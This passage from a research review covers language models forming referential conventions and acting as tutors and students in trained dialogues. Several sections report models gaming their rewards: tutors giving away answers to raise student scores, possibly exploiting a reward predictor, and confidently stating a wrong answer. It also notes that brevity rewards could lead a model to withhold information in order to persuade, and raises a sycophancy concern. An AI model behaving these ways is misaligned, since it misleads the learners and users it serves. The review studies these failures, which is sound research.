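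Over 14 rounds and 27,031 instructions, the share that people carried out as planned rose from 44.7% to 79.3%, and the average game score rose from 4.5 to 10.4. Instructions to collect three cards almost never worked at first (1.6%), but by the end a third of them did. In the last round, Kojima and colleagues brought back the first version of the program, and people carried out 45.1% of its instructions as planned. The improvement therefore came from the program, and followers had not become any better at interpreting poor instructions.

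In a separate seven-round comparison, a version that ignored people's answers to the questions and learned only from whether they had completed the plan reached a similar completion rate, though its followers were less likely to say that its instructions were correct. The similar completion rate is encouraging for systems in ordinary use, where few people would answer two questions after every sentence.

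But the follower's behaviour doesn't always show how hard they had to work. The instructions became shorter over time, and some left out a landmark that the follower needed. Kojima and colleagues examined 100 faulty instructions from the first round and 100 from the last, and found that 8 of the early ones and 26 of the late ones were underspecified. Over the same period, other problems became rarer, and the share of all instructions that were faulty fell from 68.5% to 26.8%. Underspecified instructions therefore went from about 5.5% to about 7% of all instructions, a change that could easily be chance.

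Kojima and colleagues suggest that followers made up for missing details by exploring. A follower who wanders around until they find the right card counts as a success, just like one who walks straight to it. The partners in Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's study tried to limit their joint effort, but this program learned from a signal that ignored the follower's effort. It also learned what works for followers in general, without estimating what any particular follower knew.

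### Rewarding the shortest description that works

In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a speaker model with a second model as its listener, and penalised the speaker for the words it used. Their main speaker and listener both came from Gemma-3-12B, a fairly small open model from Google. In each simulated game, the speaker had to describe four photographs or four tangrams five times each. On every turn, it generated four descriptions of the same picture, and the program recorded the listener's choice for each description.

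Suppose the target shows a brown dog on a beach and another picture shows a brown dog on a sofa. The four descriptions might be these:

| Description | Words | Listener's choice |
|---|---|---|
| "brown dog running along a sandy beach" | 7 | Right |
| "dog on the beach" | 4 | Right |
| "brown dog" | 2 | Wrong |
| "dog" | 1 | Wrong |

The shortest description that worked is "dog on the beach". The program pairs it with each description that was longer or that failed, which here means all three of the others, and marks it as the better one in each pair. If *V* is the set of descriptions and *u*\* is the shortest that worked, the pairs are:

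{ (u\*, u) : u is in V, and either u is longer than u\* or the listener chose wrongly }

Preference training then makes the better description in each pair more probable relative to the other, while keeping the model fairly close to its original behaviour. Someone using the Rational Speech Act model has to decide how heavily to penalise each word compared with a misunderstanding. Training on these pairs doesn't require that decision, because a description that fails is never the preferred one, however short it is.

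The rule can produce conventions even though it doesn't compare a description with those from earlier turns, because both models receive the game so far as input. After the speaker has used "dog on the beach" for one picture and "dog on the sofa" for the other, the listener may understand "beach" alone, which would make a single word the shortest description that works. The speaker can therefore learn to be brief when the history of the game allows it, and to be more explicit otherwise.

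Vaduguru and colleagues then tested the speaker with human listeners in 123 games of 20 turns. With photographs, its messages became 41% shorter during the game, while listeners' success rose by about 15%. With tangrams, the messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. Listeners also responded faster as pictures came up again. Some of this must come from familiarity with the pictures, but by the last repetition listeners were also faster with this speaker than with comparison speakers not trained to be brief. Short messages take less time to read, so speed isn't proof of a convention. The speaker also kept reusing words from its earlier descriptions and introduced fewer and fewer new ones, which is better evidence of a convention.

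To find out whether both parts of the rule were needed, the researchers trained other speakers on only one part each. One speaker was trained to prefer understood descriptions to misunderstood ones, regardless of length, and its messages grew by 7% during the game. People understood it more often than the speaker trained on both parts, but had much more to read. Another was trained always to prefer the shorter description, which in the example would be "dog", and the listener's accuracy on photographs fell almost to chance. This speaker was tested only with model listeners (GPT-5-mini for the photographs), but people would hardly do better with a speaker that isn't trained to be understood. Both parts are therefore necessary for efficient conventions, although pressure to be brief seems to make the speaker somewhat harder to understand.

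For an earlier form of preference training, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, searched 2,000 television scripts for things that characters first described at length and later mentioned more briefly. Some of their preference pairs favour the brief phrase over repeating the long one. Others favour the long phrase at the first mention, so that the model doesn't use shorthand before a listener could understand it.

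The trained models were then tested in a game where they described everyday objects to another model, GPT-4o-mini, without naming them. Over six repetitions, Gemma-2-9B's messages became 26% shorter and Llama-3.1-8B's became 14% shorter. The models had learned from human conversation how people shorten their messages, but they had no feedback from a listener on whether a short phrase had worked.

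Human speakers in the same game ended up with messages of about 17 characters, compared with Gemma's 31. But the human figure excludes about a third of the participants, who kept changing their descriptions, apparently because they thought the instructions required it. Vaduguru and colleagues found that six of their 12 human speakers didn't settle on consistent descriptions of tangrams. The smooth shortening usually described is an average across people, some of whom don't shorten their descriptions at all.

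### What a single turn leaves out

None of these methods gives the speaker a reason to teach, because each considers only one utterance at a time. Takmaz and colleagues' simulator checks a single description, Kojima and colleagues' program learns from how people carry out a single instruction, and the preference pairs compare different wordings for a single turn.

In the leopard game, the preference pairs would discourage the speaker from mentioning the name. "The spotted one" takes three words, and "the leopard, the spotted one" takes five. Both work with a listener who doesn't know the name, so the rule marks the shorter one as better. If the leopard comes up five times, as each picture did in the simulated games, repeating the short description takes 15 words. Giving the name and the description once and saying "leopard" from then on takes only nine, provided the listener learns the name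 straight away. But this plan starts with the longer description, which the rule marks as worse.

A speaker that planned over several rounds, like Morris and Yurovsky's, could choose the longer description. To train one with preference pairs, researchers could play out the rest of the game after each alternative and compare the total number of words and mistakes. This would take much more computation, and the totals would depend on everything else that happened in the game. The listener would also have to be able to learn. Takmaz and colleagues' listeners can't, but Vaduguru and colleagues' listener can at least pick up a new name within a game, because it sees the earlier turns.

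Rewarding a model for success and brevity can also work against the listener. Vaduguru and colleagues give the example of a model that quickly persuades someone to choose a product by withholding important information about it. None of these experiments measured what the listener knew afterwards.

### People and GPT-5

General-purpose models might not need special training if they can form conventions just by talking to a partner. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5. Each pair saw 10 tangrams and took turns as director and matcher for 50 rounds, with every figure coming up once in each of five blocks. The director sent one description, the matcher chose a figure, and both then saw whether the choice was right. The human participants were students, who weren't told whether their partner was a person.

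| From the start of the game to the end | Two people | Two copies of GPT-5 | A person and GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81% to 93% | 56% to about 99% | 54% to about 70% |
| Words per description | 20 to 6 | 58 to 56 | Fell to about 30 |
| Overlap with the previous description | 0.23 to 0.43 | Highest throughout, ending at about twice the human figure | 0.23 to 0.30 |

Overlap here is the number of distinct words that two successive descriptions share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. If "leaping dancer, long arm" becomes "leaping dancer", the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. A long description repeated word for word scores 1. The measure therefore favours speakers who repeat themselves over those who shorten, which explains some of the high overlap in dialogues between copies of GPT-5. Their rise in accuracy is better evidence that they learned from earlier rounds.

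GPT-5 and the students also described the figures differently. Analogies, such as "the ice skater", made up 68% of descriptions in pairs of people but only 5% in pairs of GPT-5, where the rest mostly or partly described the geometry. Directors were more likely to keep the wording of a description that had worked than one that had failed, except when GPT-5 directed a person. People also wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to each other, which gave them less reason to settle on a short shared name.

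In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them as the game went on. With this "humanlike" prompt, messages in mixed pairs were about as short as those between people. Accuracy was somewhat better than with the original prompt (p = 0.04) but still far below that of human pairs, and overlap was lower too. Two copies of GPT-5 playing together with the same prompt were brief, accurate and consistent. GPT-5 can therefore form short conventions, and its wordiness isn't the main reason it struggles to form them with people.

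Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need to interpret what they see in similar ways. The description "leaping dancer" works only if the matcher can see a dancer in the figure, and two copies of the same model are likely to see similar things. This similarity didn't help at the start, when pairs of GPT-5 were about as inaccurate as mixed pairs. It may have helped them recover from mistakes, because each copy could make good use of the other's corrected descriptions.

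Vaduguru and colleagues' speaker did improve with people, so a model and a person can develop conventions under some conditions. But their task was easier than Jones and colleagues' game. It had four pictures instead of 10, and the model only had to speak, without also having to interpret whatever the person came up with.

### Baskets, and why the results disagreed

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) found that even copies of the same model didn't improve together, in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*. They used GPT-5.2 and pictures of baskets, which have no obvious individual names. The director had to get the matcher to pick 12 baskets out of a larger set and put them in order, and the two could chat freely. Each pair did this four times without swapping roles. The 89 pairs covered every combination of person and model.

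Accuracy rose from 80% to over 90% for pairs of people, but fell from 92% to 77% for pairs of GPT-5.2. When GPT-5.2 directed a person, accuracy started at about 85% and dropped by roughly 15 percentage points per round. When a person directed GPT-5.2, accuracy started lower than in any other combination and didn't improve. Pairs of GPT-5.2 also used about 1,350 words in the first round, three times as many as pairs of people, and were using no fewer by the last round.

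When a GPT-5.2 director described a basket to another copy of the model, about 60% of the content words had also been in its previous description of that basket. Shortening a description doesn't lower the score on this measure, so "leaping dancer" after "leaping dancer, long arm" would score 100%. The overlap figures in the two studies therefore can't be compared directly.

Accuracy fell partly because the model failed to form conventions, and partly because it sometimes described the wrong basket or lost its place in the order. The experimental setup may have contributed to these problems. GPT-5.2 could read the earlier conversation but could no longer see the earlier pictures, so it had to work out which basket an old description referred to. The prompt also called the baskets in earlier feedback "DIFFERENT baskets", when they were the same ones in a new order. A director who believed this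 would have little reason to reuse an old description.

*Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by members of both teams, had pairs of GPT-5.2 and pairs of GPT-5.5 match baskets over five rounds. Some pairs received a general request to be "concise but informative". Others received an insistent demand, adapted from Jones and colleagues' humanlike prompt, for one or two words in later rounds.

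| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Words per round, general request | 1,251 | 710 |
| Words per round, insistent demand | About 465 | About 173 |
| Accuracy in the last round, insistent demand | 92.5% | 97.5% |

With the insistent demand, GPT-5.5 went from about five words per basket in the first round to fewer than three in the last. With the general request, both models stayed wordy and shortened their wording only slightly. The researchers conclude that the difference in prompts explains why the earlier studies disagreed.

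This is convincing for length, though the two prompts also differed in other ways, such as the format of the answers. It doesn't explain accuracy, which was high in the follow-up even with the general request. In both follow-up conditions, the models could now see pictures from earlier rounds, and the prompt correctly described the baskets as the same ones. These changes seem a more likely reason that accuracy no longer collapsed.

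It is also unclear how well the failure to shorten measures a model's understanding of its partner. Two copies of GPT-5.2 lose very little by exchanging 1,250 words per round, but a person would have to read them all. The follow-up included no people, so it can't show whether a model would notice a human partner's impatience, or whether GPT-5.5 would do better than GPT-5 when paired with a person. GPT-5.5 was the newest model available to the researchers, but none of the models in these studies is current.

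Copies of a model can also share much of their wording without having formed a convention, because they would have used the same words anyway. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested for this by matching turns from copies of GPT-5 that had never interacted but were describing the same tangram at a similar stage of the game. About 98% of turns contained wording shared by both copies, whether or not the two had played together. For people, the odds of shared wording were almost seven times higher between real partners than between those who had not played together. GPT-5's turns were about eight times as long as people's, so some overlap was almost inevitable.

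Other models have had similar trouble. *TRACE* (2026) reports that in 2025 Zhao and Conwell tested pairs of GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on tangrams. None formed conventions comparable to those of human pairs, whose accuracy rose from 78% to 96%.

If copies of a model do well together because they describe and interpret things alike, pairs of different models should do worse. In their original basket study, Zeng, Li and colleagues paired GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. With GPT-5.2 directing, accuracy fell from 92% to 50% when Gemini was the matcher, and from 25% to 8% when Claude was. With Claude directing GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 33% to 63%, still well below that of human pairs. The researchers ran each combination at most twice, and the problems with the pictures and the prompt presumably affected these games too. Still,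 the results are a reason to test a speaker with people as well as with a copy of itself, as Vaduguru and colleagues did.

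## Training models on dialogues between teacher and student

The partners who described tangrams and baskets saw the same pictures, so neither had much to teach the other. Researchers have also paired models so that one knows more than the other. For example, a teacher model that can see the solution to a maths problem talks with a student model that has to solve it. In some experiments, they train the student to make better use of the teacher's comments. In others, they train the teacher, and have to stop it from giving away the answer.

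### A student that has to use the comments

A common way to improve a model's reasoning is to set it a problem, let it answer once and reward it if the answer is right. This gives the model no practice in taking advice. Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, turned such problems into conversations:

1. The student attempts the problem, and a program checks the answer.
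2. If the answer is right, the conversation ends and the student earns a reward of 1.
3. If the answer is wrong, the teacher comments on the mistake. The teacher can see the solution, or the results of tests on the student's code, but has instructions not to reveal the answer.
4. The student tries again. If it hasn't succeeded by the last turn allowed, the reward is 0.

The reward covers the whole conversation, so a student that first answers wrongly can still earn the full reward if it uses the teacher's comment well. The teacher can be a copy of the student, because seeing the solution gives it enough of an advantage. Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026), from the same group, found in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* that training with a stronger teacher made little difference. Their student had four attempts per problem in training, but in tests it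 kept improving for up to ten attempts.

Klissarov and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, on difficult maths problems. When they tested it with a teacher on other maths problems, it nearly matched Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, whereas training on single answers had improved it only slightly. The benefit also carried over to other subjects, where a teacher again commented on the model's mistakes.

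| Score with a teacher's comments | Before training | Trained on single answers | Trained on conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI) | 20.5 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| Programming (Codeforces) | 33.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Language puzzles (Linguini) | 42.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |

The average gain is about seven points, but two-thirds of it comes from the language puzzles, which may be a special case. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of conversation to compare teachers that could see the answer with teachers that couldn't. On the language puzzles, letting the teacher see the answer raised students' success rate within ten attempts from 19.5% to 46.3%, but it helped much less on the other tasks. A user who doesn't already know the answer may therefore benefit less from the trained model than these scores suggest.

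Conversation training also improved the model's performance on most of ten multi-turn tasks that had no teacher. The average score rose by about five points, mostly because of large gains in navigating mazes, decoding circuits and sorting words into groups. The model got slightly worse at editing code and at one word game.

### Better advice, or just more attempts?

To check whether the teacher had given the answers away, Klissarov and colleagues searched its comments for the solution and had a language model judge whether each comment revealed it. These checks flagged an average of 0.3% of cases, far too few to explain the differences between models. A comment can still provide much of the solution without stating the answer. In one sample dialogue, the teacher named the exact term that the student had failed to cancel and described the correction it should look for. The student, which had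 not received the conversation training, repeated its old answer anyway.

A student can also raise its score just by trying again, because a problem counts as solved once any attempt succeeds. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, a student that ignored its teacher would still solve 67% of problems within five attempts. Cupiał and colleagues measured this effect in 13 models without any special training. On olympiad maths problems, ten attempts raised success by 20.7 percentage points with no comments and by 36.9 points with the best available teacher. Across their four tasks, retrying alone produced between 43% and 56% of the gain with the best teacher. These shares understate the importance of retrying, because the researchers picked the best teacher for each student after seeing the results.

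All the versions of Gemini had the same number of attempts, so extra attempts alone can't explain why conversation training worked better. But the trained model may have made better use of them. In the sample dialogues, the untrained model often repeats a wrong answer word for word, while the trained one tries something new, which helps even if the comment is useless. Klissarov and colleagues don't report how the trained model does when it tries again without a comment. That result would show how much of the improvement comes from using the advice.

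Cook and colleagues provide some evidence that the advice matters. They measured the probability the student assigned to the correct answer after each of the teacher's comments. This probability rose during the conversation for a model trained on successful conversations, but showed no clear trend for the untrained model.

### Learning to anticipate the teacher

In another version of the method, the model learns both to solve the problems and to predict the teacher's comments. The teacher could see the solution when writing each comment, but the model has only the conversation, so to predict the comments well it has to find the mistakes itself. Klissarov and colleagues then removed the teacher and let the model criticise its own attempts. The model performed better this way than the trained student did with a teacher who could see the solution.

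This is surprising, because criticism from the model itself adds no new information. It also contrasts with Cupiał and colleagues' finding that untrained models gained little more from criticising their own work than from trying again. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that practice on a real teacher's comments keeps the model from repeating its own biased criticism without making progress. Ikram, Scarlatos and Lan (2025), in *Exploring LLMs for Predicting Tutor Strategy and Student Outcomes in Dialogues*, found that Llama 3 and GPT-4o struggled to predict what a maths tutor would do next. But the model may not need to predict the teacher very accurately for this practice to help, because a comment that differs from the teacher's can still point to a real mistake.

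### When the teacher is wrong

During training, the student received a comment only after a wrong answer, and always from a teacher with access to the solution or test results, so it never had a reason to defend its answer. Like the pragmatic robot, it may trust its user too much, and someone who objects to a correct answer could talk the model out of it. Klissarov and colleagues also worry that their method might encourage sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts. In one sample dialogue, the trained model does check the teacher's objection against its own working before accepting it. A better test would be to object confidently to its correct answers.

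The student also loses what it was taught when the conversation ends, because its weights change only in training. It has become better at being taught, but a user will have to repeat the same explanation in the next conversation.

This training is also slow to teach the model to ask questions, as a good student does. Cook and colleagues sped this up by first training the model on dialogues in which they had replaced some of its wrong answers with questions. To produce these questions, they showed the model the solution and told it to ask something that would help a person who hadn't seen it. After further training with rewards, the model was more than five times as likely to ask for clarification when a user revealed a problem piece by piece, and it made far fewer premature guesses.

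### Watching an expert correct a novice

Models also learn from teaching that they only observe, such as online discussions in their training text where experienced programmers correct beginners. In *Representing Expertise Accelerates Learning from Pedagogical Interaction Data*, Yu, Kaushik and Thompson (2026) studied this on a small scale, using written records of paths through a grid of 400 cells.

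A traveller earns 100 points for reaching the goal, but loses one point for each ordinary cell on the way and 20 for each cell in certain penalty areas. Taking up to 18 extra steps to avoid a single penalty cell therefore gives a higher score. An expert knows where the penalty areas are and goes around them, while a novice knows only where the goal is and takes a direct route. If the novice makes two moves in a row inside a penalty area, the expert takes over and finishes the path.

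Yu and colleagues trained small neural networks from scratch, each on 100,000 paths and without a map. Some were trained only on expert paths, and others only on paths that began with a novice. The networks then had to generate new paths.

| Test | Trained on expert paths | Trained on novice paths with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| The direct route is safe | Did well | Did well |
| The direct route crosses a costly area | Usually went around it | Reached the goal, but went through it |
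| The path starts in a costly area | Failed to write a valid path | Sometimes reached the goal, in some cases by the best path |

The networks learned to continue paths the way similar paths had continued in training. Expert paths never enter a costly area, so they contain no examples of getting out of one. The corrected paths contain many, but they also show the novice walking in, and nothing in the record marks that part as the mistake. A network trained on them therefore copies both the error and the recovery.

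In a second study, Yu and colleagues added marks to show who was acting. They put a novice mark at the start of each novice's path, and an expert mark where the expert took over, or at the start if the expert acted alone. They trained networks on mixtures of corrected paths and complete expert paths. When only 0.5% of the paths were complete expert paths, networks trained with marks wrote the best path about 30% of the time on tests where the direct route was a poor choice, while networks trained without marks almost never did.

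With marks, the network can learn two ways of travelling and distinguish between them, so the expert's actions after taking over become further evidence of how experts travel. A control experiment supports this explanation. When Yu and colleagues replaced the corrected paths with uncorrected novice paths, the networks did worse, as long as complete expert paths made up no more than about 5% of the data.

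To get this benefit, the researchers had to put an expert mark at the start of the path they wanted the network to write. Without that cue, a network trained on fully marked data failed entirely. Hiding some of the marks during training made the network less dependent on the cue, but without it, the network still wrote the best path only about as often as complete expert paths appeared in its training data. When that share was 0.5%, the network almost never wrote the best path.

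People who learn from experts' examples, like the students in Shafto and colleagues' rectangle experiment, usually know who the expert is. The networks needed this information too, and in the network experiment it was always accurate. In a real discussion, the expert can be hard to identify because the most confident contributor may be the novice.

### Rewarding a tutor for the next answer

To train the teacher instead of the student, researchers have to decide what counts as good teaching. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, score a tutor's reply by combining two predictions:

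s = λ · y + (1 − λ) · r

Here *y* is a separate model's estimate of the probability that the student's next answer will be right. The rating *r* is GPT-4o's assessment of whether the reply is accurate, identifies the student's mistake and gives a useful hint without stating the final answer. The weight λ is usually 0.5. Scarlatos and colleagues collected several possible replies at each point in a dialogue and paired better-scoring replies with worse ones. They then used preference training on these pairs to make a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, more likely to produce the better replies.

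In one example, Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 for half a dozen. The student forgets to subtract what she paid and says she makes $60 profit on each dozen.

| Tutor | Reply | Chance of a right answer next | GPT-4o's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Points out that the strawberries cost money, and says to try again | 33% | 4 out of 10 |
| GPT-4o | Works out the profit on half a dozen and asks for the total | 59% | 10 out of 10 |
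| Trained model | Asks for the cost of half a dozen: what is $50 divided by 2? | 84% | 10 out of 10 |

With equal weights, the trained model's reply scores 0.92 and GPT-4o's about 0.80. The trained model's question is a sensible next step, but the model has also learned to ask easy questions because they get right answers, and a student can divide 50 by 2 without understanding profit. The rating is supposed to discourage such shortcuts, but it isn't very strict, since GPT-4o's reply got full marks even though it did half the problem for the student.

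Across the whole test set, the average predicted chance that the student would answer correctly was 65% with the trained model, 49% with GPT-4o and 45% with the human tutors. The same predictor had chosen the training examples, so the trained model may have learned to exploit the predictor's mistakes, as Takmaz and colleagues' speaker may have done with its simulated listener. No real students were tutored at any stage. In the dialogues that Scarlatos and colleagues used, crowd workers had played the tutors and GPT-3.5 had played the students. Two university students later compared replies to 50 turns and ranked the trained model's highest on average, but their rankings hardly agreed (a correlation of 0.06).

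### Why a tutor gives the answer away

A prediction about the next answer doesn't show whether the student can solve the problem. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, tested this directly with a simulated student. Their tutor, based on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, talks with another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, about a maths problem. The student then makes eight attempts at the same problem with the conversation still in view. The tutor's reward is:

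reward = (share of attempts that succeed) − λ · (1 if any judge rejects the conversation, otherwise 0)

The judges are language models that reject a conversation if the tutor gives away too much, talks too much or sounds unnatural.

Suppose that the student succeeds on 90% of attempts when the tutor announces the answer, and on 55% when the tutor asks careful questions. Without a penalty, the tutor does better to announce the answer. If the judges always catch this, the tutor does better to ask questions once λ is above 0.35. Rewarding a tutor only for the student's success is therefore not enough to make it teach, because it can state the answer, just as a parent who cares only about the right tap can say "the spotted one".

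This is what happened in training, as results on 500 new problems show.

| Tutor | Rise in the student's success, in percentage points | Conversations in which the tutor gave the answer away |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained with no penalty | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained with λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Trained with λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Trained with λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
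| GPT-4o with a tutoring prompt | 33.1 | 35.2% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash, a specialised tutor | 4.3 | 0.9% |

The penalty worked, but the student's success also fell. It isn't clear how much this matters, because some of the student's success without the penalty came from copying. LearnLM almost never gave the answer away, but the student hardly improved.

A tutor can seem to guide a student well while giving them a wrong answer. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present a conversation about a problem in which someone pressed a calculator's square root key instead of the square key and got 9. The original number must have been 81, so the right answer is 81², or 6,561. The tutor wrongly says that the answer should have been 81, adds that it isn't giving the answer away, and then congratulates the student for repeating it.

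### Testing without the tutor's words

*The Assistance Dilemma* traces the problem to the test. If the student retakes the same problem with the tutor's words in view, giving the answer away looks like excellent teaching. The tutor described there therefore earns its reward from a different test. The student gets a new problem that needs the same method but has different numbers or a different story, and sees only its own side of the earlier conversation. The reward depends on how much of the possible improvement the student achieves:

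gain = (success after − success before) / (1 − success before)

A student that goes from 40% to 55% has gained 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, which gives a reward of 0.25. The tutor receives this reward only if a judge finds that everything the tutor said was correct and that it didn't give away the solution. Otherwise, the tutor receives a fixed penalty.

The new test alone did not stop the tutor from handing over solutions, even though an answer to the old problem is no help with the new one. When the researchers removed the judge's two conditions, a small tutor handed over the solution in 61% of conversations, compared with 31% when the conditions applied. The student's gain was almost the same, at 0.23 and 0.25. Handing over the solution no longer increased the reward, but it didn't reduce it either, so training did not discourage it. Each version was trained only once, so the exact percentages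 are uncertain.

Similar gains from such different tutors also suggest that the simulated student's improvement is a poor measure of teaching quality. Much of that improvement seems to come from working on a similar problem, whatever the tutor said, as Cupiał and colleagues' students improved just by trying again.

The researchers also retested the earlier tutor from Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues and found that it gave away the solution in 83% of conversations. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B gave away the solution in 93% of conversations on the new measure and 29% on the old one, so most of the difference from the earlier results comes from how the two teams measured it. The new judge also counts a tutor as giving away the solution if it leaves the student only trivial work.

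Training the largest of the new tutors, which has 27 billion parameters, raised the student's gain from 0.22 to 0.29 and left the share of conversations in which the tutor gave the solution away at 9%. The tutor's behaviour changed more than these results did. Requests for the student to justify a step rose from 9% to 22% of its moves, although the reward did not explicitly include them, and it stopped assigning work for the student to do alone. Human teachers withdraw their help over several problems, but each training conversation covered only one. Morris and Yurovsky's planner teaches less near the end of the game for a similar reason.

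### Does the tutor adapt to the student?

All of these teachers respond to what the student does, but they can do this without estimating what the student knows. Klissarov and colleagues' teacher can compare a wrong answer with the solution and comment on the difference. The expert on the grid takes over after two bad moves, no matter who the novice is.

Scarlatos and colleagues use a learner model, but only to help select training examples. The model estimates how well the student has mastered each skill that a question requires, then combines the estimates to predict the student's next answer. The finished tutor receives only the conversation and has to infer from it what the student knows.

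The two tutors trained with a simulated student have less reason to tell students apart, because each had only one, Llama-3.1-8B. A tutor can still benefit from diagnosing that student's mistakes, because they vary from problem to problem. *The Assistance Dilemma* describes the student's knowledge as hidden information that the tutor must infer, as in Morris and Yurovsky's POMDP. But a tutor that had only learned which questions usually help Llama would also earn a high reward.

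In another test from *The Assistance Dilemma*, the 27-billion-parameter tutor took over existing tutoring conversations halfway through. In the collection that Scarlatos and colleagues had used, where the students were simulated, a model trained to recognise good teaching rated the tutor's reply above the human teacher's 89% of the time, up from 82% before the tutor was trained. In a second collection, the figure fell from 84% to 82%. The tutor's replies are therefore rated highly in conversations with students other than Llama, but this test doesn't show that they suit one student better than another.

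Seeing more of the conversation could help a teacher work out what a student knows. Cupiał and colleagues found that success rose when models could see five earlier exchanges instead of one, particularly in programming when the teacher was better at the task than the student. But the student could see the same exchanges, so the improvement doesn't show that the teacher was adapting to the student. They also found that in 29% to 41% of comparisons between two teachers of the same student, the teacher that was worse at the problems got better results.

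A clearer test would use two students who make the same mistake after showing different knowledge earlier. One might have calculated a percentage correctly, while the other had avoided percentages. If the tutor adapts, its replies should differ, and each student should do worse with the reply meant for the other. Language models made good use of a learner's route when choosing which links to reveal on a map, so some may pass this test without being trained as tutors.

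### Tutors with real students

Two recent experiments measured what real students learned, but in both, the AI tutors were prompted language models that hadn't been trained on students' results. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and measured their progress on material for the GRE, an exam for graduate school applicants. Students with AI and human tutors made equivalent gains, here meaning a difference of less than a quarter of a standard deviation. Each AI tutor chose what to teach as well as how to explain it.

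Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, tested adaptation to individual students more directly. They analysed results from 770 students at ten high schools in Taipei who took a five-month programming course. Every student could talk to the same chatbot, which had instructions not to give answers until the student had made a real effort. Half the students worked through a fixed sequence of problems from easy to hard. For the others, a program matched the difficulty of each problem to the student.

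The program keeps an explicit learner model for each student, made up of many guesses about their starting level, learning speed and highest attainable level. After each problem, it gives more weight to the guesses that best explain what happened, including how many serious attempts the student needed and whether they asked the chatbot about ideas or just for the answer. It then simulates different sequences of problems, finds the one that should lead to the best performance, and sets the first problem in it.

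Students with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without AI. Both groups had the same lessons and the same chatbot, so the choice of problems is the likely cause. Chung and colleagues' analysis suggests that the adaptive sequence worked mainly by keeping students more engaged. The experiment is good evidence that estimating what each student knows can help a tutor choose the next problem, but it didn't test whether the chatbot should also use the estimate to decide what to say.
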